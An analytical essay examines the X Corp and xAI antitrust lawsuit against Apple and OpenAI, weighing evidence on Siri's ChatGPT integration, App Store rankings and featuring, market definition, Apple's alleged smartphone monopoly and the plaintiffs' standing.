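The stronger counterargument is about how easily a chatbot can reach users, rather than the number of prompts. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington considered Microsoft's efforts to keep a rival web browser, Netscape, off new computers. Anyone could still download Netscape, but the court found Microsoft's conduct unlawful because, although it had not closed every channel to rivals, "it did bar them from the cost-efficient ones". X Corp and xAI could make the same argument about Siri, which offered a shorter route to a chatbot than a separate app did.

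How much *Microsoft* would have helped X Corp and xAI depends on whether Siri was a cheap and effective way to win chatbot users. Microsoft's browser came installed and ready to use on nearly every new PC. In the Google case, the default also favoured the company with the contract, and Judge Mehta found that most people never change it. On the iPhone, the ChatGPT extension was off until the user turned it on, so people's tendency to keep the default worked against OpenAI.

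Judge Mark Pittman gave no reasons when he let the case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025), so his order does not show whether he thought the 55% figure plausible.

### How many people used it

Apple and OpenAI have not published how many prompts Siri sends to ChatGPT. The best evidence on use is in court papers filed by OpenAI, which came out on 23 September 2026, after Apple had left the case. In *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*, Mendes (2026) reported that OpenAI was asking the court to rule before trial.

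OpenAI told the court it had expected a "halo effect" from Apple's brand, along with new subscriptions. A month after the launch, it cut its forecast of how many extra weekly users the integration would bring. By the summer of 2025 it had concluded that the integration was "dramatically underperforming", according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI partly blamed the setup process, because users had to go through several steps to turn ChatGPT on. It also complained that few people were using Apple Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*.

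The filing also bears on the dispute over exclusivity: OpenAI said it had asked Apple for two years of exclusivity and Apple had refused.

OpenAI had two motives to call the integration a failure. It was defending itself against Musk's companies, which could have used a successful integration as evidence, and it had fallen out with Apple, which sued it in July 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. But OpenAI says it cut its forecast in January 2025, seven months before X Corp and xAI sued. If its internal records confirm that date, they are much better evidence than a description its lawyers wrote in 2026.

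The word "underperformed" also gives no absolute numbers. To use invented figures, if OpenAI had hoped for 50 million extra weekly users and got 10 million, it would have been badly disappointed by a gain that would have delighted a smaller rival. The filing makes a figure anywhere near 55% very hard to believe, but it doesn't show whether the figure was closer to 1% or 5%.

OpenAI argued that low use weakened the claim that the deal substantially restricted competition, InternetUA reported. That seems right for the period the filing describes. Prompts that iPhone users never sent to ChatGPT could not have improved it, and Grok could not have lost many users to a feature that few people turned on. Low use would also have reduced any damages.

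The same papers could also have helped the plaintiffs. OpenAI's executives worried that Apple would quickly find another AI partner and that OpenAI would lose its head start with Apple's users, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026). So OpenAI thought that being first on the iPhone was valuable. Fortune (2025) had likewise described the integration as a prominent placement on hundreds of millions of Apple devices. A jury might have accepted that OpenAI had hoped for an advantage over its rivals. But companies often sign distribution deals for that reason, and the plaintiffs still had to show that this one damaged competition.

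### What OpenAI could do with the prompts

The second step of the loop requires OpenAI to learn from the prompts it receives, but Apple's terms bar OpenAI from training on requests from people who have not signed in.

OpenAI may train on conversations from a linked personal account, free or paid, unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". It does not train on conversations from business accounts by default. The feedback argument therefore works only for prompts from signed-in users who have left training on.

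If Siri sent 5% of its requests to ChatGPT, that would be 75 million prompts a day. If a third of them came from accounts that allow training, OpenAI could learn from 25 million. When the integration launched, OpenAI was already receiving more than 1 billion messages a day from its own app and website, so Siri would have added at most about 2.5% to its supply. Because the added conversations would be broadly similar to those it already had, they would be unlikely to make a noticeable difference to a model. If Siri sent only 7.5 million prompts a day, the addition would be about 0.25%.

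The same rules would probably have limited what xAI could gain from being in Siri. Apple presents the restrictions as protection for its users and would have had little reason to drop them for Grok. If Apple had integrated Grok on the terms it gave OpenAI, xAI could not have trained on requests from signed-out users either. xAI therefore lost only the training data from prompts that signed-in Grok users would have sent through Siri and would not otherwise have typed into the Grok app.

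The plaintiffs had a more promising version of the argument, based on customers instead of data. Someone who tries ChatGPT through Siri may later download the app, get used to it and pay for a subscription. Apple's privacy terms don't prevent that. OpenAI hoped in 2024 to gain customers this way, but the filing suggests that it mostly didn't.

### ChatGPT's share of the market

The plaintiffs had reason to exclude search engines from their definition of the chatbot market, in which they said ChatGPT had a share of 80% or more. A chatbot can draft a letter, revise it and explain the changes, which a traditional search engine can't do. Judge Mehta wrote in his September 2025 ruling on remedies for Google's search monopoly that chatbots had not yet come close to replacing search engines.

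On the other side, Apple's Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time the month before, and he attributed the fall to people using AI. Google had also begun to put AI-written answers at the top of its results, which made the boundary between search engines and chatbots harder to draw. The usual test is whether customers would switch after a small price rise, but it is awkward to apply here because most people pay nothing for either product. A court would have had to ask instead whether they would switch if the quality got worse, for example if ChatGPT began showing more advertisements.

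Counting Google searches along with chatbot prompts would reduce ChatGPT's share from 80% to about 15%. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, while OpenAI's July 2025 figure implies 3.1 billion chatbot prompts a day. A search and a prompt are not equivalent, and both figures are worldwide, but no reasonable adjustment would bring ChatGPT's share back above half.

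The plaintiffs' definition of the chatbot market was also hard to reconcile with their 55% figure. Siri on its own did not write new answers to prompts, so it fell outside that market, yet they counted all of its requests as potential prompts within it. If setting a timer with Siri is not using a chatbot, chatbot makers lose nothing when the deal leaves that task to Siri.

ChatGPT's lead had shrunk by 2026, even when counting only the main chatbot sites. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to those sites at about 87% in January 2025 and about 65% a year later. Gemini's share rose from about 6% to more than 20% over the same period, and Grok's was about 3% in January 2026. These figures are a rough guide to the market, which the plaintiffs defined by country and product, because they are worldwide and leave out phone apps, Grok inside X and Meta's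 assistant inside WhatsApp. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI also said in its September 2026 filing that its share had been falling as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok won users.

A share of 65% is still above the level at which a court can find a monopoly, so the decline did not by itself defeat the claims against OpenAI. The decline does more to weaken the feedback argument. If more prompts led to a better model and then to more users, OpenAI should have extended its lead, since it had by far the most prompts. Instead, its share fell during the first year in which it was the only chatbot company with access to Siri.

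The plaintiffs could reply that distribution seems to matter a great deal, since Gemini gained the most and Google could promote it through Android phones and its own search engine. xAI had neither a phone nor a search engine. The plaintiffs could also reply that the decline doesn't show what would have happened without the deal. ChatGPT might have lost users faster, and Grok might have reached 5% instead of 3%.

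xAI could have tested whether the deal took users from Grok by comparing two phones that Apple launched on the same day. The iPhone 15 Pro and the ordinary iPhone 15 could both run the Grok app, but only the Pro could run the ChatGPT extension. If the deal took users from Grok, Grok should have grown more slowly on the Pro after Apple switched on the integration in December 2024. Pro owners may be keener on new technology, so the test should compare changes in use on the two phones rather than levels of use. The Grok app reached the iPhone only around the time the integration began, so there is little earlier use to compare against, but xAI could still have tracked how use on the two phones diverged over the following months.

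## Whether Apple held back Grok and X in the App Store

The public dispute that led to the lawsuit began over the App Store rather than Siri. Late on 11 August 2025, Musk posted on X that Apple's behaviour made it "impossible for any AI company besides OpenAI to reach #1" in the store. He called this an "unequivocal antitrust violation" and said xAI would take immediate legal action. He also asked why Apple refused to put X or Grok in its "Must Have" section, and whether it was "playing politics". Associated Press' *Musk says he's suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025) quotes both posts and says he gave no further details.

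The two posts made separate accusations. One was about the charts, which Apple's software compiles largely from downloads, and anyone could check it against past charts. The other was about Must-Have Apps, a list of recommended apps on the store's Apps page that Apple's editors largely choose. That accusation depended on the editors' reasons, which outsiders could not see.

Sam Altman responded on 12 August. According to Smith (2025), in *Apple has a new AI problem*, he called Musk's statement "a remarkable claim" given what he had heard about Musk manipulating X to help his own companies and harm competitors. Even if Musk did manipulate X, that had no bearing on how Apple ran its store.

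Apple replied the same day that the App Store "is designed to be fair and free of bias". It said the apps it promotes come from charts, automated recommendations and lists experts draw up "using objective criteria". MacRumors' *Apple Denies Musk's ChatGPT Favoritism Claims, Says App Store Has No Bias* (2025) prints the statement, which did not mention Grok or explain why the app was missing from the list.

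### Whether a rival could reach first place

Musk's claim about first place was wrong. On 27 January 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in the American App Store, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). DeepSeek had released the app 17 days earlier. A photograph of the chart in DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) shows ChatGPT in second place. Apple had switched on the ChatGPT integration the month before, so its deal with OpenAI had not prevented a rival from reaching first place.

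Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman* that X users also pointed to Perplexity, an AI search app. This was a weaker counterexample, because the No. 1 ranking Perplexity is known for was in India. It reached that position in July 2025, after Airtel, a mobile network with 360 million customers, began offering them a free one-year subscription, according to Kanchwala (2025) in *Perplexity Tops App Store In India, Surpassing ChatGPT*. Musk had not limited his post to one country, so Perplexity does contradict it as written. But the plaintiffs alleged markets only in the United States, and a ranking in India is little evidence about those.

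Lovejoy's *Apple asks judge to dismiss absurd AI claim by Elon Musk* quotes an answer from Grok that cited both apps and concluded that Altman was right. The answer was embarrassing for xAI, but a chatbot's opinion is not evidence, and this answer did not mention the country.

A better American example came after the plaintiffs sued. On 12 August, Smith reported, ChatGPT was first among free apps in the United States, Grok was sixth and Google's Gemini was 57th. Two weeks later Google released an image-editing model nicknamed Nano Banana, and its popularity carried Gemini past ChatGPT, according to Heise's *Competition at the top of the charts*. BGR's *Apple Asks Judge To Dismiss Elon Musk's xAI Lawsuit* noted that Gemini had been the top free app for nearly two weeks when Apple asked the court to dismiss the case at the end of September. The new model's popularity is a simpler explanation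 for Gemini's rise than the one the plaintiffs could have offered, that Apple behaved better once it was a defendant.

Grok had also been climbing the charts quickly before Musk complained. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, customisable companion characters and Imagine, a tool that makes images and video. The app rose from 60th place to 29th, then to fifth after xAI made Grok 4 free, according to data from the research firm Appfigures in 9to5Mac's *New filings reveal what Elon Musk's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI is really about*. If Apple was suppressing Grok in the charts, it did not prevent this rise.

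The complaint's allegation was more cautious than the one in Musk's post. 9to5Mac quotes it as accusing Apple of "deprioritizing the apps of competing generative AI chatbots and super apps" in its rankings. DeepSeek's success does not disprove that. If Apple had lowered every rival by a few places, a popular enough app could still have reached first place, while Grok might have been fifth instead of third. Showing this would have required data on downloads as well as rankings.

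### How the lists differ

An app can do very well in one part of the App Store and be missing from another, because Apple uses different methods for each:

- Charts rank free and paid apps, both overall and within categories such as News or Productivity. Apple does not publish the formula. App analysts generally believe that recent downloads count most.
- Search results depend on how well an app's name, keywords and category match what the user typed, and on its downloads, ratings and reviews, according to Apple's guidance for developers.
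- Editors choose the featured apps. Apple tells developers that its editors consider design, ease of use, innovation, uniqueness, accessibility and translation into other languages, among other things, and that nobody can pay for a place.

A high chart position is not on Apple's published list of reasons to feature an app. Most of the editors' criteria are matters of judgement, such as how innovative an app is, even though Apple has said publicly that its experts use "objective criteria". The plaintiffs could have cited that statement to demand any written criteria Apple had.

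Categories also make rankings hard to compare. Musk described X as the leading news app in the world, but on 12 August it was 32nd among all free apps by MacRumors' count. Twitter had moved itself from Social Networking to News in 2016, so X competes in its category chart with newspapers and broadcasters instead of Facebook and WhatsApp, which makes first place easier to reach.

Even reports from the same day can seem to conflict. The Associated Press listed TikTok first, Tinder second and ChatGPT seventh on the same morning that other outlets reported ChatGPT in first place. The apps near the top of the AP's list all make money from subscriptions or other purchases, so it was probably using a revenue ranking. Anyone alleging that Apple rigged a chart would therefore have to specify which chart they meant.

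### What the complaint said about Must-Have Apps

The plaintiffs recorded the American App Store's rankings and its Must-Have Apps list on 24 August 2025, the day before they sued. X ranked first among free News apps and Grok ranked second in Productivity, but neither was on the list. ChatGPT was the only chatbot on it. The list also included Dropbox, ranked 24th in Productivity, and Tinder, ranked ninth in Lifestyle.

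The plaintiffs inferred from this that Apple was protecting its partner. They argued that without the OpenAI deal, Apple would have had no reason not to feature X and Grok more prominently. Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk's suit over AI competition* (2025), a Reuters story, also reports this argument.

Dropbox is the more useful of the two comparisons because it was in the same category as Grok and ranked 22 places lower. Its selection shows that the editors were not simply copying the chart. But Apple had never said they were, and if they chose apps on other grounds, Grok's rank gave it no special claim to be chosen.

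A short list must leave out many popular apps. If the store had 25 categories and the list had 50 places, editors who chose only from the top ten apps in each category would still have to omit 200 of the 250. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, the absence of two popular apps would not be surprising by itself. The plaintiffs picked two apps on the list that made the omission look strange. A fair test would have covered the whole list and counted how many other category leaders were missing.

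The absence of every chatbot except ChatGPT is harder to dismiss as chance. But an editor who wanted one chatbot on the list would probably have chosen ChatGPT without any deal, since it was by far the most popular. The rest of the list could help show whether this happened. Including only one chatbot would look ordinary if the editors had generally chosen one app of each kind, but Apple would have needed to explain it if they had included several competing streaming services, dating apps and payment apps.

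AppleInsider's *Elon Musk's antitrust claims dismissed by Apple, cites curation for safe discovery* (2025) gave some independent support to the plaintiffs' view that Apple promoted ChatGPT more than Grok. It reported that ChatGPT appeared in featured categories and that the store was displaying a large promotion for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August, while Grok never received that kind of editorial support. Apple says its editors pay particular attention to apps with significant updates, which could explain the GPT-5 promotion, but Grok 4 was also a significant update.

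The inference that Apple held back X is weaker than the one for Grok. Apple's deal with OpenAI gave it a possible reason to play down other chatbots, but X is mainly a social network. The plaintiffs could argue that X contains Grok, or that Apple feared X would become a super app. The super app motive was unrelated to ChatGPT's popularity, so the plaintiffs needed separate evidence for it.

### Delayed updates and refused requests

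The complaint also alleged that Apple had delayed approving updates to the Grok app and had refused xAI's requests to feature Grok, including for Imagine.

Apple reviews every new app and update before users can download it. A delay can hurt a company that has advertised a release date for a new feature. The damage to a chatbot maker is limited, however, because its model runs on its own servers. xAI could switch Grok users to a better model without Apple's approval, but it needed approval for changes to the app itself, such as a new screen, button or camera function.

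Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. In 2024 it reviewed more than 7.7 million and rejected more than 1.9 million, about a quarter. Held-up updates are therefore common, and the allegation means little without the dates on which xAI submitted each update and Apple approved it, the reason Apple gave for any delay, and the same information for ChatGPT.

Apple's review times for Grok and ChatGPT are best compared using similar updates, such as two that only fixed bugs. Suppose Apple took five days on average to approve a Grok update and one day to approve a ChatGPT update. The difference could reflect favouritism, but if the slow Grok updates added companion characters or image generation, reviewers might simply have had more to check. Apple had the records for both companies, so the plaintiffs could have settled this in discovery more easily than almost anything else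 in the case.

Remarks by Phillip Shoemaker, who directed app review at Apple until 2016, lend the allegation some plausibility. He told congressional investigators that senior executives would find pretexts for removing apps, particularly those that competed with Apple's own services, according to an October 2020 report by the House antitrust subcommittee. Tim Cook had told the subcommittee in July 2020 that Apple treated every developer the same.

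Shoemaker knew the process from the inside, and his account is a reason not to take Apple's assurances on trust. But he had left years before Grok existed, and he was describing apps that competed with Apple, whereas Grok's main competitor in August 2025 was OpenAI. If he was right, executives had interfered with app review for commercial reasons in the past, but that doesn't show that anyone did so to Grok.

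The refused requests are weaker evidence than the delays. The App Store has nearly two million apps and Apple features only thousands of them, so most developers who ask for promotion do not get it. How Apple worded its refusals might have mattered. A form letter would have been almost no evidence, but an email telling xAI that Apple could not feature Grok because of Apple's relationship with OpenAI would have been among the most important documents in the case.

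### Grok's content as an explanation

Apple did not publicly say why it had left Grok out. Several journalists suggested the reason was Grok's content. Grok had made antisemitic posts in July 2025, and in August it gained what xAI called a "spicy" mode, which produced sexual material. MacRumors mentioned adult-themed content, including fake images of celebrities. AppleInsider thought the phrase "safe discovery" in Apple's statement might refer to these episodes, and BGR considered them a more likely reason for Grok's absence than any wish to harm competition.

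This explanation fits the Imagine request particularly well, because Imagine included the spicy mode and was attracting criticism for sexualised fakes of real people when xAI asked Apple to promote it. An editor could have declined for that reason, even without a deal with OpenAI.

The explanation that Apple declined to promote Grok because of its content fits the other facts less well. It does not explain why Gemini and Claude were missing from Must-Have Apps, or why Apple would have refused xAI before July 2025, if it did. Apple also continued to distribute Grok, so it evidently did not regard the content as bad enough to remove the app. Apple could consistently distribute an app that it chose not to promote, but it would have been relying on its editors' taste and caution instead of a written rule. Companies can use such reasons as a pretext, so the plaintiffs would have wanted to see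 whether anyone at Apple had mentioned Grok's content at the time.

### Apple's answer in court

Apple argued in its motion to dismiss of 30 September 2025 that the lawsuit rested on "speculation upon speculation", according to Heise. Most of the passages reporters quoted from the motion concerned the ChatGPT deal.

The charge of speculation fits the App Store allegations well. To find an antitrust violation based on the list of 24 August, a court would have to infer that the editors left Grok out deliberately, that they did so to help OpenAI, that the omission deprived Grok of a significant number of users, and that this damaged competition as a whole. The complaint offered direct evidence only that Grok was not on the list.

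Before discovery, the plaintiffs had little way of knowing what Apple's editors were thinking. Judge Pittman let the case go ahead on 13 November without explaining why, so it is unclear whether he thought the App Store allegations could have survived on their own. He may have considered the ChatGPT deal enough for the whole case to proceed.

Within days of that ruling, xAI sought documents from the South Korean company Kakao and the Chinese company Alipay, which both run super apps. The requests included records of how those apps ranked on any App Store list, according to 9to5Mac. This suggests that the plaintiffs wanted to show a pattern beyond Grok, although evidence that Apple ranked Korean or Chinese super apps unfairly would have shown little about how it treated American chatbots.

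### What would have shown bias

To find out whether Apple lowered Grok's rank in the charts, one would compare its rank with its downloads. Suppose Grok had 150,000 downloads one day and the app ranked just above it had 100,000. A single day like that might reflect how the ranking formula treats older downloads. If it happened to Grok for months, and to other chatbots but not to games or shopping apps, it would be strong evidence that Apple had interfered.

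Outsiders cannot run this test reliably. Research firms sell download estimates, but they base them partly on chart positions, so using them to check the charts is circular. Apple gives each developer its own download figures, so xAI knew its exact numbers, but it would have needed the figures for competing apps from Apple or from their makers.

The complaint's account of Must-Have Apps covered one list on one day. A 2019 New York Times investigation provided more useful evidence about App Store rankings. It examined six years of search results and found that Apple's own apps had recently come first for at least 700 search terms, in some cases ahead of much more relevant or popular competitors. Apple denied any deliberate favouritism, but by then it had changed the algorithm so that fewer of its own apps appeared at the top.

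Older versions of the Must-Have Apps list could have helped either side. If ChatGPT joined the list in 2023, soon after its iPhone app came out, the 2024 deal cannot explain why it was added. If it joined in the week Apple signed the deal, and another chatbot was removed at the same time, the plaintiffs' claim would be much stronger. X's history on the list would be just as informative, because Twitter was an established app long before Musk bought it or Apple had any agreement with OpenAI.

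The plaintiffs would also have had to show that the Must-Have Apps list mattered. Apple tells advertisers that nearly 65% of App Store downloads come directly after a search, and people who want ChatGPT or Grok can type its name. Apple's reports to developers count downloads from searching and browsing separately, so OpenAI's report would show the most downloads the list could have produced for ChatGPT. If all browsing produced a hypothetical 4% of ChatGPT's downloads, the list could not have produced more, and Grok's loss from being left out would probably have been even smaller.

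### Whether favouring an app is illegal

Even if the plaintiffs had proved that Apple deliberately promoted ChatGPT over Grok, that alone would not have violated the Sherman Act. Under Section 1, they would also have needed evidence that OpenAI had bargained for the placement, or for Apple to hold Grok back.

Even paid promotion is usually lawful. In *R.J. Reynolds v. Philip Morris* (2002), competing cigarette companies argued that Philip Morris hid their brands by giving shops discounts in return for the best display space. A federal court in North Carolina ruled against them, partly because shops still sold the competing brands and could leave the programme at short notice. Similarly, Apple may have displayed ChatGPT more prominently in the App Store, but anyone could still download Grok.

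Placement can become part of a violation when a dominant company combines it with other misconduct. In *Conwood v. United States Tobacco* (2002), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld damages of $1.05 billion, after trebling, against United States Tobacco, the leading American maker of moist snuff. The company's sales staff had removed a competitor's display racks from shops without permission and misled shopkeepers about which products sold well. The crucial difference is that Apple was arranging its own store, while United States Tobacco interfered with displays in other people's shops.

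Under Section 2, the plaintiffs would not have needed to prove an agreement, but they would have had to show that Apple's lists helped it keep a monopoly in smartphones. American authorities have been reluctant to treat biased rankings as exclusion. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation into whether Google had pushed competing services down its search results, after concluding that Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements for users. In 2023 Judge Mehta, whose judgment against Google otherwise helped X Corp and xAI, rejected before trial a claim by a group of states that Google gave specialised search companies such as Yelp poor positions on its results page. He found that the states had not shown harm to competition in the markets they alleged.

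European law is stricter. The EU fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above competing ones, and its highest court upheld the decision in 2024. But even that case involved a company favouring its own service, and Apple did not own ChatGPT.

The App Store allegations would therefore have helped X Corp and xAI most as supporting evidence. Proof that Apple had delayed Grok's updates, or kept it off a list at OpenAI's request, would have made it easier to believe that Apple and OpenAI had also agreed to keep other chatbots out of Siri. Without such proof, a jury would have had to interpret a recommended list that included Dropbox but not Grok.

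## Whether Apple was protecting the iPhone from super apps

Claims 2 and 3, the two against Apple alone, concerned its alleged smartphone monopoly. Neither X Corp nor xAI makes phones, so they had to explain how keeping Grok out of Siri could shield the iPhone from Samsung's phones or Google's. Their explanation depended on super apps, which the complaint mentions nearly 80 times, by 9to5Mac's count. It had five steps:

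1. Siri sends ChatGPT prompts that Grok might have received, so Grok improves more slowly.
2. X contains Grok, so X becomes a weaker super app.
3. Fewer people use X in place of the iPhone's own functions, such as messaging and payments.
4. Fewer of them switch to a cheaper phone when they next buy one.
5. Apple faces less competition and can keep iPhone prices high.

Steps 3 and 4 are easiest to picture in China. Someone in Shanghai who chats, pays, shops and books taxis in WeChat can replace an iPhone with a Xiaomi, sign in to WeChat and carry on much as before. An American who relies on iMessage, Apple Pay and iCloud would lose more by switching. Musk wants X to become an American WeChat, and the plaintiffs alleged that Apple was hindering this. In its requests to Kakao and Alipay for documents, xAI said the OpenAI deal "protects Apple's monopoly and keeps iPhone prices high".

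JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) noted that the suit draws on *United States v. Microsoft*. Netscape's browser could not replace Windows, but programs written for the browser could have run on any computer, which might have made buyers care less about having Windows. The appeals court held that Microsoft had broken the law by suppressing this threat early, and did not require proof that Netscape would have succeeded. A super app could threaten the iPhone in a similar way. But Microsoft acted directly against Netscape's browser, whereas Apple's deal with OpenAI could harm X only through Grok.

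### What Apple feared

Eddy Cue testified in the Google case in May 2025 that people might not need an iPhone in ten years, "as crazy as it sounds". He was arguing that technological shifts such as AI give newcomers a chance. The plaintiffs cited the remark as evidence that Apple saw AI as a danger to its most important product.

Cue spoke 11 months after Apple announced the ChatGPT integration, so his testimony is only indirect evidence of Apple's thinking when it chose OpenAI. Apple also had a reason to emphasise competition from AI, because Judge Mehta was deciding what to do about Google's search monopoly, and one option would have ended Google's payments to Apple. Evidence that AI threatened Google would weaken the case for such a drastic remedy. Cue was also talking about AI in general, which includes ChatGPT.

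The plaintiffs took Apple's internal remarks about super apps from an antitrust suit that the US Department of Justice brought against Apple in 2024. One Apple manager warned that allowing super apps to become the main way people play games, book cars and make payments would "let the barbarians in at the gate". A presentation to Apple's board described super apps as a "major headwind" to iPhone sales in countries where they were popular, because customers there could easily change phones. In 2017 Apple also noted the risk that an American company would build a super app and turn phones into interchangeable hardware.

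These remarks are good evidence that people at Apple believed steps 3 and 4. They don't support steps 1 and 2, because they aren't about chatbots, and the 2017 warning came five years before ChatGPT existed. A company can also respond lawfully to a product it fears, for example by making a better phone. The plaintiffs needed evidence connecting Apple's fear to the OpenAI deal, such as an email from early 2024 suggesting that ChatGPT's place in Siri would keep Grok or X weak.

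### The Justice Department's suit

The Justice Department's suit, which attorneys general from 20 states joined, is in federal court in New Jersey. It alleges that Apple used its App Store rules and developer agreements to hold back products that might make people less reliant on the iPhone. Super apps are one of five examples, along with streamed games, messaging, smartwatches and digital wallets. The department says Apple restricted mini programs, the small apps that run inside a super app. It says, for example, that Apple made developers list them as plain text instead of showing icons, and stopped them from using Apple's payment system.

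Apple (2025) denied this in its formal answer, saying that its rules "allow and support such apps" and that many are in the App Store. Apple had loosened the rules by then. In January 2024, two months before the government sued, it announced that mini programs could use its payment system. In November 2025 it cut its commission on many of their sales to 15%. These changes make it harder to argue that Apple was still trying to stop super apps when X Corp sued, though they don't excuse any earlier restrictions.

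On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the government's case in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc*. Apple filed its answer four weeks later, with discovery, summary judgment and trial still to come. The government's search case against Google took almost three years to go from complaint to trial, and at that pace the Apple case would reach trial in early 2027. When X Corp and xAI sued in August 2025, they could cite a ruling that the government's allegations were plausible, but not a finding that Apple held a smartphone monopoly.

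That ruling still helped X Corp and xAI. Robin Crauthers, an antitrust lawyer, said in TechTarget's *Examining Elon Musk's xAI Lawsuit against OpenAI, Apple* that their claims against Apple were a subset of the government's, so they might also survive a motion to dismiss. She expected the plaintiffs to have more trouble finding evidence. The claims did survive the motion, but the two cases overlap less than "subset" suggests, because the government objects to rules that Apple imposed on super apps, while X Corp and xAI objected mainly to Apple's deal with OpenAI. If the government proves that Apple has a smartphone monopoly, it will have proved half of what claim 2 required, but not that the ChatGPT deal protected that monopoly.

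### Whether Apple has a smartphone monopoly

X Corp and xAI put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65%, as the government did. The government also alleged a narrower market, "performance smartphones", and put Apple's share of it at 70%, according to Midpage's *United States of America v. Apple Inc* (2025). X Corp and xAI did not allege this narrower market, so they did not have to argue about which phones belong in it.

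Even the share of all smartphones depends on how one measures it. If Apple sells five phones at $900 each and its rivals sell five at $480, Apple has 50% of the phones sold but 65% of the revenue. The research firm Canalys, which counts phones shipped, estimated Apple's American share at 49% in the second quarter of 2025, down from 56% a year earlier, while Samsung's rose from 23% to 31%. Apple's share over a whole year would be higher, because it usually launches new iPhones in September and sells fewer in spring. Still, on some measures its share is close enough to the usual 50% threshold that the choice of measure matters. X Corp and xAI included Claim 3, for attempted monopolisation, partly in case Apple's share fell short of that threshold.

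A 65% share of the smartphone market is enough to start a monopoly case, and the plaintiffs also had evidence that Apple would be hard to dislodge. BGR's *Here's Why Elon Musk's Antitrust Case Against Apple Is Going To Fail* called the idea that Apple has a smartphone monopoly "questionable", which goes too far if it means the claim was bound to fail.

Part of that evidence was that 89% of iPhone owners buy another iPhone. Owners may stay because Apple has made leaving difficult or because they like their phones, and the figure doesn't show which. Android users are loyal too. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a survey firm, found that 91% of American Android users stayed with Android in 2017, compared with 86% of iPhone users who stayed with Apple. But an Android user who stays can still move from Samsung to Google or Motorola, so loyalty to Android does not give any one manufacturer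 the same power. To separate the two explanations, the plaintiffs could have looked at what happened when iPhone prices rose. If few customers left when Apple raised prices without improving the phone, that would have been much better evidence of monopoly power than the loyalty figure.

The plaintiffs also pointed to companies that had tried to enter the market and failed, including Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon launched its Fire Phone in July 2014 and took a $170 million charge on it within months. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business that year and wrote off $7.6 billion a year later. Both companies had enough money and engineers. They failed partly because developers had little reason to write apps for a phone few people owned, and few people wanted a phone without those apps. This is a barrier to entry even if Apple did nothing to create it. However, the examples are old, and poor products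 also contributed to the failures. Reviewers disliked the Fire Phone, and Amazon initially charged as much for it as Apple did for an iPhone.

This gave the plaintiffs a respectable case on monopoly power, which was probably the strongest part of claims 2 and 3. They would have had more trouble showing that Apple's conduct had injured them in the smartphone market.

### Whether X Corp and xAI were the right companies to sue

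Unlike the government, a private company bringing an antitrust case must show that it suffered antitrust injury. This means harm of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, caused by whatever made the defendant's conduct unlawful. The rule comes from *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, had bought several failing bowling centres and kept them open. Rival centres sued, saying they would have earned more if those centres had closed. The Supreme Court ruled against them because antitrust law does not protect companies from having to compete, even if the purchases that kept their competitors open were illegal.

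Courts also ask whether the plaintiff is a suitable party to enforce the law, a requirement known as standing. In *Associated General Contractors v. Carpenters* (1983), the Supreme Court considered how directly the conduct had harmed the plaintiff, how speculative the damages were, and whether someone closer to the harm could sue instead. Suitable plaintiffs are usually customers or competitors in the affected market. The obvious plaintiffs would be iPhone buyers if Apple were overcharging for iPhones, or Samsung if Apple were shutting out other phones.

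Sullivan (2025), in *Elon Musk's lawsuit against Apple*, suggested that the court might question xAI's standing because it was a direct competitor. In the chatbot market, that would normally help xAI, since a competitor shut out by an unlawful deal is a natural plaintiff. Standing was harder to establish in the smartphone market, where xAI did not compete.

Apple objected that the five steps were "speculation on top of speculation", in MacRumors' wording, and that description is fair. Each step assumes the one before it, and the harm to competition among phones comes only at the last. X Corp and xAI said they had lost business at the first two steps, as makers of a chatbot and an app. They had to convince the court that this loss was part of the same injury as higher iPhone prices.

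The plaintiffs answered that a super app can threaten a phone monopoly without being a phone, much as Netscape threatened Windows without being an operating system. They argued that if Apple weakens such an app to protect its monopoly, it directly harms the app's owner. *Microsoft* supports the first point. But the government brought that case, so the court did not have to decide whether Netscape could have sued for damages.

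A later case, *Novell v. Microsoft* (2007), did address that question. Novell, which had owned the WordPerfect word processor, sued Microsoft over how it had treated office software in the 1990s. Novell argued that its programs could run on several operating systems and so threatened Windows. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, let Novell sue over harm to the market for operating systems, even though it was neither a customer nor a competitor in that market at the time. This is probably the most useful precedent for X Corp, but courts in Texas do not have to follow it. WordPerfect was also an established product that Microsoft had allegedly undermined directly, while X's super app was still mostly a plan.

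Novell eventually lost in 2013, when another appeals court, in Denver, held that Microsoft had been free to stop sharing the Windows features Novell wanted to use. Apple could have made the same refusal-to-deal argument about access to Siri.

X Corp could compare itself to Novell because it ran the app that allegedly threatened the iPhone. xAI's connection to that threat was less direct, since it supplied the chatbot inside the app. Although the two companies had common ownership, each still had to show its own injury.

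The plaintiffs might have had an easier case as customers. If X Corp had bought iPhones directly from Apple for its staff, and Apple's monopoly had raised their price, X Corp would have suffered the kind of injury antitrust law covers. But the damages would have been tiny compared with the billions the plaintiffs wanted. A hypothetical overcharge of $100 on each of 5,000 phones comes to $500,000, or $1.5 million after trebling.

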